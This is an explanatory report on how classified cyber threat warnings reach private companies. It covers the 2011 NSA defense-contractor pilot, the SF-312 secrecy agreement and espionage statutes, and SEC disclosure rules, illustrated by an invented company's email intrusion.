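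The placement doesn't remove the secrecy rules, so an engineer who returns with better judgment about threats may still have to recommend a change without fully explaining why.

James Clapper, a former US Director of National Intelligence, told The Cipher Brief when the British center was still new that it was a "great experiment", but that it was too early to judge. He doubted that GCHQ shared all its information with industry all the time. He also thought the United States would struggle to copy the center because American companies are so much more numerous, and pointed out that the American government had already given many people in industry security clearances. A few dozen placements might cover most of the important companies in one British industry but only a tiny part of the US defense industrial base, which has more than 100,000 members.

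### The 2011 test with defense contractors

The pilot that preceded Enhanced Cybersecurity Services provides the most direct public evidence on whether secret indicators help. The Defense Department ran it with Homeland Security. About 20 companies took part, and the pilot was planned to last 90 days, according to an August article from what is now the Department of War (2011).

The NSA supplied signatures, which are indicators that software can match against network traffic. The signatures went either to the contractors or to internet providers that carried the contractors' traffic, such as AT&T and Verizon. The recipients used them to detect and block attempted break-ins. Senator Carl Levin explained this design in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on U.S. Strategic Command and U.S. Cyber Command* (2012).

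The design worried privacy advocates. EPIC, which sued for records about the pilot, cited a Washington Post report that the NSA's program would monitor all traffic that certain internet providers carried to selected contractors. Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn hoped the program could be the start of "something bigger."

About halfway through the pilot, Lynn announced that it was working and had already shown the department "hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen." He seems to have meant signatures that were new to the government. The companies might already have known about many of them, which would make the number weaker evidence for the program.

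The Defense Department commissioned Carnegie Mellon University to assess the pilot, and the Washington Post reported the results in January 2012. Levin told the Senate the main finding was that the NSA had provided few signatures the companies did not already know. In many cases the contractors had also detected advanced threats with their own methods that did not use signatures. These methods look for unusual behavior, such as an engineer's account copying thousands of files at night, so they can catch hackers whose tools and addresses nobody has seen before. Levin added that the NSA probably did not know about these methods.

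SANS's *NewsBites* (2012), a security training organization's newsletter, reported more of the study's findings. Some of the NSA's signatures were out of date when the pilot began, and the information often stopped nothing that the companies could not have stopped themselves. But the internet providers had shown that the NSA could trust them with its data, the government had not needed to monitor private networks directly, and companies with weaker defenses had benefited most.

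The last finding limits how far the disappointing result applies. The companies in the pilot operated Defense Department networks, and some sold security services, so they probably knew more about hackers than most contractors did. A signature familiar to them might have been new to a valve maker with three people in its computer department. The study therefore showed that secret signatures added little for well-defended companies in 2011, but it did not fairly test how much they could help small ones.

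Two of the newsletter's editors disagreed about what it meant. John Pescatore, a security analyst at Gartner, thought it confirmed that intelligence agencies are generally no better than private industry at blocking attacks, although they are better at following attackers and gathering intelligence. Alan Paller, SANS's director of research, replied that the pilot had been quite successful for contractors that did not sell security services. The big security companies already had some of the NSA's signatures, he wrote, but had not been using them to block attacks on everyone else.

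General Keith Alexander, who led both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, defended the pilot before the Senate. He said the assessment had come early and the exchange had since improved. He argued that each side saw attacks the other missed, so both would do better by combining what they knew. In Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Chief Says DIB Pilot Has Taught DoD How To Better*, he acknowledged initial shortcomings and said the department had applied the lessons.

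A week earlier, in the House Armed Services Committee's *Budget Request for Information Technology and Cyber Operations Programs* (2012), Representative Michael Conaway had made the same criticism more pointedly. He asked Alexander how officials could be sure that they were not protecting "secrets" that private companies already knew. Alexander replied that he could answer more easily in a classified setting, but said the NSA could tell from a company's defenses whether it had a particular signature, and could see afterward which companies had been attacked successfully because they lacked it.

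If so, the government could have measured how much each secret signature added by counting the attacks that the signature stopped at companies that did not already have it. Alexander gave no such figure in public. Madelyn Creedon, an assistant secretary of defense who testified beside him, said the department was already expanding the pilot.

Delay may explain part of the poor result. If a group changes its addresses every week, an address could be useless by the time a company is allowed to block it, even if every agency meets the usual seven-day deadline for tearline requests. The pilot avoided the need for tearlines by putting classified signatures into protected equipment, but those signatures could still be out of date when they were installed.

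### What auditors have found

Auditors have published little about whether classified warnings improve companies' defenses. They have published more about how information moves inside the government, and those findings are not encouraging.

In a fiscal year 2023 audit, GAO examined how the Defense Department handled cyber incidents, including those at contractors. It interviewed officials and security providers and held two discussion groups with contractors. The department had not yet decided whether to tell all the relevant offices about incidents that security providers detected at contractors. Officials who might have used one contractor's intrusion to warn another could therefore go uninformed, regardless of either company's clearance. GAO made six recommendations, including better sharing of information about contractors' incidents, and the department agreed with them.

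The DoD Inspector General made recommendations to several military cyber organizations in November 2018. Cyber Command and the agency that runs the department's networks agreed to theirs. The NSA and the Cyber Crime Center, two of the organizations contractors most depend on for threat information, did not comment on the draft report, so the recommendations to the NSA were still unresolved when the final report came out.

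An earlier GAO audit examined a Homeland Security system that used signatures to protect civilian federal agencies rather than companies. The agencies had mixed views on whether the system's alerts were useful, and they sometimes disagreed with the department about whether an alert had been sent. The department measured some aspects of the system's performance, but not the quality or effectiveness of its detection and blocking, so it could not describe the system's value.

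In the case GAO examined, secrecy does not explain the lack of public evidence, because officials had not collected the measurements needed to assess the benefits of sharing. Classification is the usual explanation, and it surely holds for some programs. INSA's *Challenges and Opportunities of Enabling Information Sharing* (2024), a paper from an intelligence and national security trade association, notes that classification makes it hard to quantify those benefits publicly.

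### The argument over classification

Critics argue that agencies keep too much cyber threat information secret. *Information-Sharing with the Private Sector* (Chinn, Furches and Woodward, 2014), an article in a US military journal, described a "systemic tendency to overclassify" it. Dave Weinstein, then New Jersey's chief technology officer, told CyberScoop that agencies had long been overcautious about disclosing information on cyber incidents, and that this had created a divide.

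Companies can respond by buying intelligence elsewhere. CyberScoop also quoted the security specialist Robert Lee, who said that companies had made limited use of government programs such as Homeland Security's because they could turn to firms like FireEye, CrowdStrike and Symantec. A commercial firm can send customers an indicator, such as an internet address, as soon as its analysts find it, and customers can discuss it with anyone their contract allows. The government may send the same indicator later and restrict who can hear it, which makes the commercial version more useful.

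The agencies reply that an indicator can reveal more than it seems to. If Country A's hackers have used an address against only one target and it then appears in a warning, they know that someone was watching either the target or them. INSA makes a similar point about commercial intelligence. It says outsiders can sometimes infer a sensitive capability from what a company knows, and hackers may then change their behavior to avoid it. The agencies must also keep the trust of partners such as the Dutch.

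These are good reasons to protect some indicators, but they don't apply to an address that several security firms have already published. Conaway's question in 2012 was therefore a sensible test. If officials checked commercial reports before classifying information, they could classify only what wasn't already public. They might still sometimes have to hide that the government knew about a published threat.

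### What the agencies can add

The agencies' strongest claim is that they can see attacks from the attacker's side, as the Dutch did with Cozy Bear. A commercial security firm usually works from its customers' computers, so it learns about a new operation when the operation reaches one of them.

Alexander told the Senate that the NSA had watched from abroad as an adversary tried to take about three gigabytes of data from a defense contractor. Officials then had to reach someone at the company and tell them to stop the theft, which Alexander compared to sending a letter through the post while the attack moved at the speed of a network. The example shows that the NSA could see an attack the contractor apparently couldn't, but that seeing it was not enough to stop it. Alexander did not say whether the warning arrived in time.

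He preferred to make the exchange automatic. In March 2013, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said the government needed a way to give industry classified information that industry would have to protect. He compared internet providers to an electronic road toll system. The government would tell them to look for a red car, and they would report where it was going and stop it "at network speed." This could work well for a known address or program, but it would not tell the contractor why someone wanted its data.

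Attribution and motive are harder to automate, and the agencies may know things about them that commercial firms can't easily learn. Security firms can group attacks by shared tools and habits, and they often name a country, but they generally can't read the order that sent the hackers to Calloway. If the agencies told Calloway's head of security that a supervisor had ordered the hackers to break into two of the company's suppliers, she would know that changing Calloway's passwords was not enough. She could check every connection with those suppliers and watch for emails from them, which would help even if the hackers replaced all their tools.

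An attacker's motive can also affect how much a company should spend on defense. A criminal who finds one company too difficult will often try another, but an intelligence service that needs a particular engine design may keep returning for years, which makes a temporary fix a poor investment. INSA argues that knowing who is behind an attack helps defenders develop specific countermeasures quickly and supports law enforcement. A briefing that leads an executive to fund a defense before the next attempt could be more useful than hundreds of indicators, although a study like Carnegie Mellon's would not count it as a detection.

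There is little public evidence of this happening, even from the 2013 bank briefing. An executive may also leave a briefing alarmed but without knowing any better what to do. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare companies' budgets, searches and repairs before and after briefings, and ideally compare them with those of similar companies that got only the tearline. Much of that information belongs to the companies, which have their own reasons to keep it private.

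For most companies, simpler measures are likely to come first. Alexander told the Senate that a former head of the NSA's defensive branch had estimated that basic security practice could stop 80 percent of attacks. That was one official's rough estimate, but it suggests that a company with unpatched software and weak passwords has better uses for its money than a secure reading room. *Unclassified and Secure*, a study of defense contractors' networks, proposed giving small contractors free or discounted security tools because many of them can't afford adequate protection.

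Knake (2019) took a similar view of most companies, testifying that unclassified government programs, commercial products and cooperation within industries met their needs. But in *Sharing Classified Cyber Threat Information With the Private Sector*, Knake argued that critical infrastructure companies can't protect themselves from hostile governments without federal help and should have their own classified network. A power company that knows an intruder is preparing to cut off electricity in a war, rather than steal customer records, might isolate different systems first. It could not learn the intruder's aim from a list of internet addresses.

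## What the secrecy agreement covers and what it leaves free

Before hearing a classified briefing, an employee normally signs Standard Form 312, a contract with the United States government that covers secrets the employee receives from the government. The contract does not usually stop the company from using and discussing its own records of a break-in, even if an agency has a classified report on the same break-in. An employee who has seen both the records and the report has to remember which facts came from the government.

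### The form, clause by clause

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, reprints the form and answers common questions about it in its *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*. The booklet uses the 2000 edition of the form. The government has since revised the form, but the main promises are the same.

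Clause 1 defines the information that the signer must protect. The definition covers spoken and unmarked information, so an official's spoken warning counts. It also covers unclassified information that meets the standards for classification while officials are deciding whether to classify it. It does not cover information that the government might classify later.

In clause 2, the signer confirms having had a security briefing that explained how to check whether someone else may receive a secret.

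The central promise, in clause 3, is never to disclose classified information to anyone without either officially verifying that the government has authorized the recipient or getting advance written permission from the responsible agency. A signer who is unsure whether something is classified must ask an authorized official before telling anyone else. An employee may therefore have to stay silent during an attack until someone at the agency responds.

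The next four clauses deal with penalties and property:

- Under clause 4, a signer who breaks the agreement may lose their clearance and any job that depends on it. The clause also warns of criminal charges.
- Under clause 5, the signer gives the government any money earned from an improper disclosure.
- Clause 6 lets the government seek a court order to prevent a disclosure, among other remedies.
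- Under clause 7, the information remains the government's property or under its control, and the signer must return classified materials on request or when the job ends.

Under Clause 8, the promise lasts for life unless the government releases the signer in writing, even if the signer changes jobs or gives up a clearance. But the duty ends for any information that the government declassifies. Under Clause 9, the rest of the agreement stays in force if a court strikes down part of it.

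The form also preserves the signer's existing rights to communicate with Congress, report wrongdoing to an inspector general and use other whistleblower protections, but it creates no new right to reveal secrets. According to ISOO, the main federal whistleblower law does not protect employees who disclose information without authority when they know, or reasonably should know, that it is classified.

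Under the same standard, a signer is liable under the agreement only if they knew or should have known that the information was classified and that their action would or reasonably could disclose it. Merely speculating that something is secret is not enough. Security staff can disclose a secret through actions other than talking, such as ordering an oddly specific search.

The government can revoke a private company employee's clearance, keep them off classified projects and sue them, but it can't fire or discipline them. It can also act against the employer, for instance by ending a contract or seeking damages under it.

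### The criminal statutes

The form lists several criminal laws, two of which matter most for threat briefings. The U.S. Code's *§ 793. Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information* protects information relating to the national defense, and its wording does not require a classification marking. Someone who lawfully has such information commits a crime by willfully giving it to a person who is not entitled to receive it. If the information is not in a document or other object, the person sharing it must also have reason to believe that it could harm the United States or help a foreign country.

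An employee could break this law without wanting to cause harm, for example by repeating a secret to an uncleared chief executive to protect the company. A separate provision punishes gross negligence that lets defense information leave its proper place or reach the wrong person. It also punishes anyone entrusted with the information who knows of such a loss and fails to report it promptly to a superior. The maximum sentence is ten years.

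Section 798 is narrower. It covers classified information about codes and intercepted communications, along with anything the government learned by intercepting a foreign government's messages. The U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully disclose this information to an unauthorized person or use it in a way "prejudicial to the safety or interest of the United States." The maximum sentence is again ten years, and a convicted person forfeits any proceeds.

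Much intelligence about hackers comes from interception, so this second law could apply to many threat briefings, but prosecutors rarely use it. TRAC, which compiles records of federal prosecutions, showed two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026 on its page for the U.S. Code's *Sec. 798. Disclosure of classified information*.

### Enforcing the promise in court

The leading case on such agreements is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised in 1968 not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. He later published a book about its activities in South Vietnam without submitting the manuscript. The government conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information.

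The Court nevertheless awarded the government Snepp's profits, which already included about $60,000 in advances. It chose this remedy over damages because it thought that nobody could measure the harm from such a book, and that a jury trial over punitive damages might force the CIA to reveal secrets.

Justice John Paul Stevens and two colleagues dissented. They argued that Snepp had revealed no secrets and so had not harmed the interest his contract protected, and that no statute, contract term or established legal rule justified taking his profits. An article on the legal site Just Security also criticizes the Court for ruling without oral argument or full briefing and for dealing with Snepp's free-speech claim in a footnote.

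Snepp v. United States supports the government's power to enforce secrecy agreements, but Snepp promised much more than a company employee does. His contract covered any information about the CIA, while Form 312 covers only classified information. Even so, the government accepted that Snepp had a general right to publish unclassified information.

ISOO advised in its booklet that the form did not require signers to submit their writing for review, though anyone worried about including a secret could choose to. The 2023 edition of the form added a sentence on this subject, so people who sign today should read the current text before relying on that advice.

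### What binds the company

Form 312 binds the individual employee, and the employer is not a party to it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) describes the form as an agreement between the United States and an employee, who may work for the government or for a contractor, licensee or grantee.

A company in the industrial program signs its own contract, the security agreement that the Department of Defense (2020) publishes as DD Form 441. According to OMB.report, a website that carries federal paperwork filings, the agreement is legally binding, and a company must sign it before it can receive a facility clearance. The company agrees to follow the industrial program's rulebook and to let government representatives review its security at reasonable intervals. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, but the terms continue to apply as long as the company has classified information.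 The government promises to use the least restrictive classification that will protect the information.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information* limits whom the company can tell. The company may share classified information with cleared employees and subcontractors who need it to carry out a classified contract. It needs the responsible agency's specific permission before sharing the information with lawyers hired solely for a court case. It may not give classified information to a court unless that agency, or the government's lawyer in the case, instructs it to. It also needs authorization to pass one federal agency's classified information to another.

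If a secret gets out, the company must investigate its own staff. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* calls for an immediate preliminary inquiry and, if the inquiry confirms the loss, a report to the government. The final report names the person mainly responsible and describes any disciplinary action. Companies must also have a graduated scale of penalties for employees who break the rules. An engineer who reveals a secret may therefore face discipline from his employer even if he is not prosecuted.

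The arrangements are looser outside the industrial program. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 32. National Defense § 32.117.2* requires infrastructure companies that take part in Homeland Security's classified cybersecurity program to cooperate with the department's security officials. A company whose executive attends a single briefing may have signed nothing, but the executive is still bound, as is anyone the criminal laws cover.

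### What the government can classify

Officials can classify only what the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, which normally leaves out a company's own email records.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.13 Classification* applies this principle to information that a contractor develops outside a classified contract. The information is eligible for classification only if it passes two tests: it must incorporate classified information that the contractor had already received, and the government must own it at least in part, have produced or commissioned it, or control it. (Nuclear weapons information is an exception, because the Energy Department can classify some of what private parties produce by themselves.)

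A company's records can end up in a classified report without becoming classified themselves. Suppose a company gives the FBI a copy of its login records, and an agency combines them with intercepted messages. The resulting analysis may be secret, but the company still has the originals and can show them to anyone.

Employees who put a classified tip into their own words create new classified information. If an engineer writes "check this account because foreign spies are using it" in an ordinary work request, he has put a secret on an unclassified system, even if he copied nothing from the briefing document.

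The classification order, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a new connection that itself meets the order's standards for classification. The government must still own or control the compilation. An ordinary list of a company's suppliers would not qualify, but a list of only the suppliers named in a classified report might reveal what the report contained.

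### A tip about stolen email

Suppose that Bramley Software, an invented company with shares on the stock exchange, employs a security engineer who holds the right clearance and approvals. Bramley has a small classified contract and a facility clearance. An intelligence agency invites the engineer to a briefing and tells him:

> TOP SECRET. Country B's foreign intelligence service has been reading the email of Bramley's engineers since April. Its hackers log in with a password they stole from Tully Support, the supplier that runs Bramley's help desk. We know this because we intercept the group's reports to its headquarters.

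The tip has four parts, and the engineer can do different things with each:

| Part of the tip | May he act on it? | May he repeat it? | Could Bramley find it in its own records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country B's intelligence service is responsible | Yes, for example by planning for hackers who will keep returning | Only to people the government has authorized | Probably not, though a security firm might reach the same conclusion |
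| The agency intercepts the group's reports | He has little reason to, and could endanger the source | Only to people the government has authorized | No |
| The hackers are using Tully's password | Yes, if his actions don't reveal the tip | Only to authorized people, until Bramley discovers it independently | Probably, if it keeps login records |
| Someone is reading the engineers' email | Yes, with the same care | Only to authorized people, until Bramley discovers it independently | Probably, if it records who opens each mailbox |

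Form 312 restricts disclosure but does not generally forbid signers to use what they know, so the engineer can act on information he cannot repeat. He may decide to spend the week on email security instead of a new firewall. But if his choices would expose the interception, he risks breaking both the agreement and section 798.

He should also be careful with cleared colleagues. The rulebook lets Bramley share secrets that employees need for a classified contract, but a warning about the company's ordinary email may not qualify. Before telling anyone, he should ask the agency who may hear it.

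Bramley's best chance of being able to speak freely is to discover the break-in itself. Its records might show that Tully's help desk account opened 40 engineers' mailboxes at three in the morning, from an internet address that Tully never uses. The engineer could help the company get there in several steps:

1. Before the briefing, he writes down what Bramley already knows about attacks on its systems and which security checks it has planned.
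2. At the briefing, he asks what he may do, whom he may tell and what explanation he may give.
3. With the agency's agreement, he orders a review of all outside suppliers' accounts over the past year.
4. An uncleared analyst, who knows nothing about the tip, carries out the review and reports anything suspicious.
5. Bramley responds to the analyst's report.

The analyst's report should belong to Bramley. The company could give it to the chief executive, hire investigators and ask Tully to explain the logins. The engineer could discuss the report with everyone else, as long as he didn't add that it was correct, that the government already knew or that Country B was responsible. What the company must then tell its investors is a separate matter.

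Bramley would also have to report the break-in, because cleared companies must promptly send the FBI a written report of actual, probable or possible espionage at any of their locations. The company could base that report on its own records, which would give it an unclassified account of the break-in that does not depend on the tip.

This approach carries some legal uncertainty. The rule for contractors requires them to keep protecting information that officials have already classified, but it does not specify what happens when a company finds the same fact because it learned where to look from a briefing. The two eligibility tests favor Bramley, since its login records contain nothing from the government. But a review the company had already scheduled would be easier to defend than one it began the morning after the briefing. Getting the agency's agreement first, preferably in writing, would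 be safer than relying on a legal argument.

Asking too formally can also cause problems. A contractor that believes its own information may need classification must protect it as though it were classified and send it to the interested agency. The order gives the agency 30 days to decide. If Bramley submitted the analyst's report this way, it might be unable to use its own findings for a month while the hackers kept reading its email. An informal question about how to describe the findings would often be better.

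Rediscovery can also fail. If Bramley deletes login records after 30 days, it can't find evidence from April. If it never recorded who opened each mailbox, it may see a strange login but not learn what the hackers read. The engineer would then know things the company couldn't prove, and he would need the agency's help to disclose them.

### Hard cases

The engineer could check the warning fastest by asking a system administrator for every login by Tully's account since April, but the administrator would probably guess that someone had told the engineer about Tully. Reviewing all suppliers' accounts would hide the reason better but take longer, and the hackers could read more email with each extra day.

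The engineer must also think about what the hackers can see. If he orders the review by email, they may read the order. If Bramley changes only Tully's password, they will know that someone discovered how they got in. They might then wonder how the company found out, which could endanger the agency's source. Changing every supplier's password on the same day, and requiring a second form of identification at login, would look more like ordinary maintenance.

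Form 312 does not require Bramley to leave an intruder in its email. But only the engineer knows about the intruder, and he may be unable to justify an immediate shutdown without revealing the intrusion. If no ordinary security measure would work, he needs the agency to release a warning Bramley can act on or authorize him to tell someone who can order the shutdown.

Suppose the engineer had noticed one of the night-time logins in May, a month before the briefing. Because he learned of the login from Bramley's records, hearing about it again from an agency does not make it a government secret. He may tell his manager about the login, but he may not say that intelligence officials have confirmed its importance.

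He may have trouble proving what he knew and when. A dated work request from May would settle the matter, but his memory alone might not. He could also easily slip in conversation and call the login "the way they got in," when before the briefing he knew only that someone had logged in at a strange hour.

Suppose a newspaper reports that Country B has been reading the email of several technology companies, including Bramley. The leak doesn't declassify the information. ISOO explains that a signer who merely quotes a public source in the abstract does not make a second unauthorized disclosure, but one who confirms the story's accuracy does. The engineer should therefore leave the discussion to colleagues who know only what they have read.

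Colleagues without a clearance have more freedom than the engineer. They can take the article to the chief executive, demand a review of suppliers' accounts and discuss Country B. But if the newspaper published the secret document itself, cleared companies must notify the government when an employee downloads it.

If an administrator asks why the engineer suddenly cares about suppliers' passwords, the engineer can truthfully answer that suppliers often have access to many mailboxes and that the company should check how they use it. He can't give the real reason, and even "I'm not allowed to say" may reveal that he has heard something secret. At the briefing, he should ask whether he may mention that it took place, and agree on a short answer for colleagues.

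The agreement requires a briefed employee to stop answering when questions reach the secret, but it doesn't require him to invent a false story, which could mislead the people trying to fix the problem. One curious question is harmless, but a manager who kept pressing him for the secret could be reported to the government under both the industrial rules and the Homeland Security program.

### Lawful ways to object

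An engineer who thinks the secrecy is excessive should usually start by informally asking the official who briefed him about it. The detailed rules under the classification order encourage such questions because asking can prevent a formal dispute. The official may be able to explain which sentences are secret and which he can safely repeat.

He can also request a tearline, since under the order, officials are to prepare releasable versions whenever practicable. It helps to propose specific wording, such as "Bramley should check for unusual logins by its help desk supplier." That wording would disclose the supplier's role but not Country B's involvement or the interception.

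A company has less power than a government agency when it requests a tearline, because the deadlines for answering apply when one agency asks another. The engineer can ask the FBI or CISA to make the request on Bramley's behalf, but he can't make them do it. If no tearline is possible, he can seek written permission to tell a particular person, or ask the agency to give that person a one-time read-in. This might be the quickest solution when a single executive can approve the repairs.

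A formal challenge to the classification takes longer. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the engineer only to ask in writing why the information is classified. If the dispute arises under a classified contract, the industrial rules require the company to ask the contracting agency for a remedy first, then send a written challenge with its reasons and a proposed correction.

An agency usually has 60 days to respond to a challenge. If it has not responded after 120 days, the challenger can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which can decide the matter. The agency may decline to process a challenge if it has dealt with one about the same information in the past two years or if the information is the subject of a lawsuit. It must not punish anyone for a challenge made in good faith.

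Information stays classified while a challenge to its classification is pending, so a challenge is more useful against a general practice, such as classifying internet addresses that security firms have already published, than against the classification of a single warning. If the challenge succeeds, it could help with the next warning.

Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside government agencies, are the better choice if the engineer believes that officials are hiding wrongdoing. For example, an agency might have classified a report to conceal its own failure to warn Bramley, and the order forbids classifying information for that purpose. The engineer could take his evidence to an inspector general's office after confirming who there is allowed to receive it. But an agency that withholds a warning to protect a real source may be acting lawfully even if the company is harmed,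 and an inspector general may find nothing to correct.

Company staff also have weaker protection than federal employees. The main whistleblower law in the booklet protects federal employees and applicants for federal jobs from retaliation. It covers reports to an inspector general but not public disclosures of classified information. Other laws protect some contractors' employees, but coverage depends on their employer's contract, the subject of the report and who receives it. An engineer at a company with no government contract may not qualify under any of these laws.

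Congress can also receive classified information, but the engineer can't simply describe the tip to his local representative's office. Section 798 allows people to give information to a congressional committee "upon lawful demand," which covers answering a committee's request more clearly than volunteering information. Section 793 has no such exception, so the engineer must make sure the recipient is entitled to the information. He could first tell a committee, without classified details, that he is concerned about how an agency handles warnings to companies, and ask how to deliver the rest securely.

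Neither an inspector general nor a committee can normally give the employee permission to tell Bramley's chief executive what he heard. They may investigate the agency or press it to change its decision, but he remains bound by the agreement until an authorized official declassifies the information or permits him to share it.

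## How classification limits what investors are told

A publicly traded company must give investors material information, meaning anything a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy or sell shares or how to vote them. The fact that a foreign intelligence service is reading a software company's email could easily be material, even if the only employee who knows about it has promised to keep it secret. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, has separate rules for information that the government has classified and for news that would be dangerous to publish too soon.

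### Leaving classified information out

Two 1968 rules in the Code of Federal Regulations forbid companies to put classified information in their securities filings. Rule 171, *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, covers documents that a company uses to sell securities, such as a prospectus. Rule 0-6 covers the reports that public companies file afterward and the proxy statements they send shareholders before a vote. Both rules apply "any requirement to the contrary notwithstanding," so a company must leave out classified information even if an SEC form requires it.

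The two rules set out the same procedure:

1. Before filing, the company submits the information to the agency responsible for it.
2. The agency states in writing that the information is classified, or that it has not yet decided.
3. The company leaves the information out and files the agency's statement in its place.

The agency may also decide that the company can safely publish some information on the subject. It then confirms this in a letter, which the company sends to the SEC. Companies may rely on an agency's statement when they decide what to include.

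An agency's statement that information is classified could reveal a good deal. Suppose Bramley Software, the invented company whose engineer heard the secret tip about stolen email, reported the break-in and attached a letter from the NSA saying that some of the details were classified. Investors and the hackers would both learn that the NSA was interested in the attack, and the hackers might start looking for the leak in their own network. The NSA would have good reason to prefer a filing that met the form's requirements in general terms, because it would need no letter.

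No agency statement of this kind about a cyberattack seems to be publicly known. Defense contractors appear to do mostly without such statements, giving investors totals and withholding the details. Lockheed Martin, for example, reported $1.7 billion of losses on classified programs in the last quarter of 2024 without identifying them. Large contractors also warn in their annual reports that secrecy limits what they can tell investors about classified work, which makes its risks harder to judge.

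### The four-day report

The SEC (2023) requires companies to report material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form they use for important events between regular reports. Once a company decides that an incident is material, it has four business days to describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the business. It may leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response.

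The four days start when the company makes its decision, not when it discovers the break-in, but it must decide "without unreasonable delay." It may not postpone a committee meeting or rewrite its procedures to gain time. It also may not wait until its investigation is complete if it already knows hackers have reached its most valuable systems.

A company can hold back the report only if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can add another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, a risk to national security can justify a final 60 days. Any further delay requires a special order from the SEC.

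These delays are hard to get because the harm must come from the publication itself. A break-in at a weapons maker may seriously harm national security, but the company must still report it on time if it can describe it in general terms without causing further harm. Many federal contractors had hoped that the exception would cover attacks on their defense work, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, but Department of Justice guidelines (2023) largely ruled this out.

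Under the guidelines, a delay might be justified if, for example, a company has found hackers using a software flaw that nobody can yet repair, or is still removing them from a power grid. Usually only the government would know of other reasons, such as a planned arrest or a confidential source. The department considers publication riskier when a company learned of a break-in only because an agency told it, as Bramley did. In such a case, the agency can ask the company to agree to a delay and then recommend one through the FBI. The Attorney General may also hold back only part of the report, so that a company might publish when an attack happened but not how.

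Skadden's *FBI, DOJ and SEC Publish Guidance* (2023) explains that a company's four days to disclose an incident keep running while it waits for an answer to its request for a delay. The FBI has warned that it will reject late requests, according to Baker Botts' *FBI and DOJ Issue Guidance to Companies on Requesting Reporting Delays* (2023). The Department of Justice therefore advises companies to call the FBI before they have decided whether an incident is material. The SEC has reassured companies that sharing information with the government does not by itself mean they have decided the incident is material.

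Companies had used the provision several times by June 2024, according to a Justice Department official cited in TheCorporateCounsel.net's *Cybersecurity: Delay Provisions Being Used* (2024). On September 12, 2025, the Justice Department approved a delay for F5, which makes equipment that manages network traffic. F5 (2025) reported the break-in the following month and disclosed the delay, but not the reason for it.

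Five financial trade groups want the SEC to repeal Item 1.05. In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a joint letter sent in April, they called the delay provision too narrow and complex because companies must make their case to the government while still working out what happened. They also argued that early publication alerts the hackers and leaves agencies less time to warn others. They propose that companies report attacks under Form 8-K's general heading for other events, which has no fixed deadline. Some companies already do, and by the groups' count, Item 1.05 reports fell by more than half in 2025. The SEC was reviewing its disclosure rules in 2026, but the overhaul it proposed in November concerned executive pay, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

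### Why only the delay has a time limit

Rule 0-6 bans companies from publishing classified information. In a footnote to its 2023 release, the SEC wrote that a company should follow this rule if its report about an attack would include classified information, whether or not the Attorney General has approved a delay in reporting.

| | Classified information (Rule 0-6) | Delayed report (Item 1.05) |
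|---|---|---|
| What the company holds back | The classified information | The whole report, or the part the Attorney General names |
| Who decides | The agency responsible for the information | The Attorney General |
| What investors see in the meantime | The rest of the filing and the agency's statement | Nothing about the incident, if the delay covers the whole report |
| How long it lasts | Until the government declassifies the information | Up to 120 days, unless the SEC allows more |

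The difference makes sense because the government controls classified information and may need to protect an intelligence source for decades. A delayed report, by contrast, contains the company's own facts, which it could normally publish at any time, and the danger usually passes once a manufacturer repairs the flaw or the police make arrests. If Rule 0-6 expired after 120 days, a company would have to publish secrets that its employees had promised to keep for life.

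Investors get less protection under Rule 0-6 than under the delay provision. The SEC designed the delay, including its time limits, to balance security against investors' need for information. An official who classifies a report about hackers does not have to consider that need.

Agencies normally can't classify a company's own login records, and this would be a much bigger problem if they could. Rule 0-6 could keep Country B's role in the Bramley attack, and the intercepted messages that revealed it, out of filings for many years. But once Bramley had found the strange logins in its own records, the government would ordinarily have to use the delay provision to keep them from investors, and could do so for only a few months.

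### Bramley prepares a report

Bramley's engineer heard the tip in June. Suppose Bramley's chief lawyer, who has no clearance, decides which incidents are material and signs the company's 8-K reports.

The SEC lets a company assign this decision to its board, a committee or one or more officers, and advises it to give them enough information to decide. The engineer can't give the lawyer that information. Bramley could instead assign the decision to an executive with a clearance. But if that executive heard the tip and declared the incident material, Bramley would have four business days to file a report, and an agency's statement might be all it could lawfully include.

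Whether Bramley already "knows" about the break-in is a difficult legal question. SEC rules require a company to disclose only information that it knows or can reasonably obtain. The law usually treats what employees learn in their work as known to their employer, but an exception could help Bramley. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, an employee's knowledge does not count as the employer's if the employee owes someone else a duty not to tell the employer. A secrecy agreement with the government seems to create such a duty.

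Bramley could not rely on this completely. A court might notice that the engineer heard the tip because of his job, and that Bramley had sponsored his clearance. Shareholders who sued for fraud would also have to prove intent or recklessness, and federal courts disagree about whose state of mind counts as the company's. Bramley's position would be weaker if the engineer had helped write the statement that misled the shareholders.

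Finding the break-in independently would solve most of these problems. Once an uncleared analyst has found the suspicious logins by Tully Support, the help desk supplier, the lawyer can read the analyst's report and decide whether the incident is material. She might file this:

> On June 26, Bramley Software determined that a material cybersecurity incident had occurred. An unauthorized person used a supplier's account to open the mailboxes of about 40 engineers. The earliest access the company has found was in April. The company has closed the account and is investigating whether the person copied product designs.

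Everything in this report comes from Bramley's own records. It does not name Country B, but Item 1.05 does not specifically require a company to identify its attackers, and many companies do not know who attacked them when they file.

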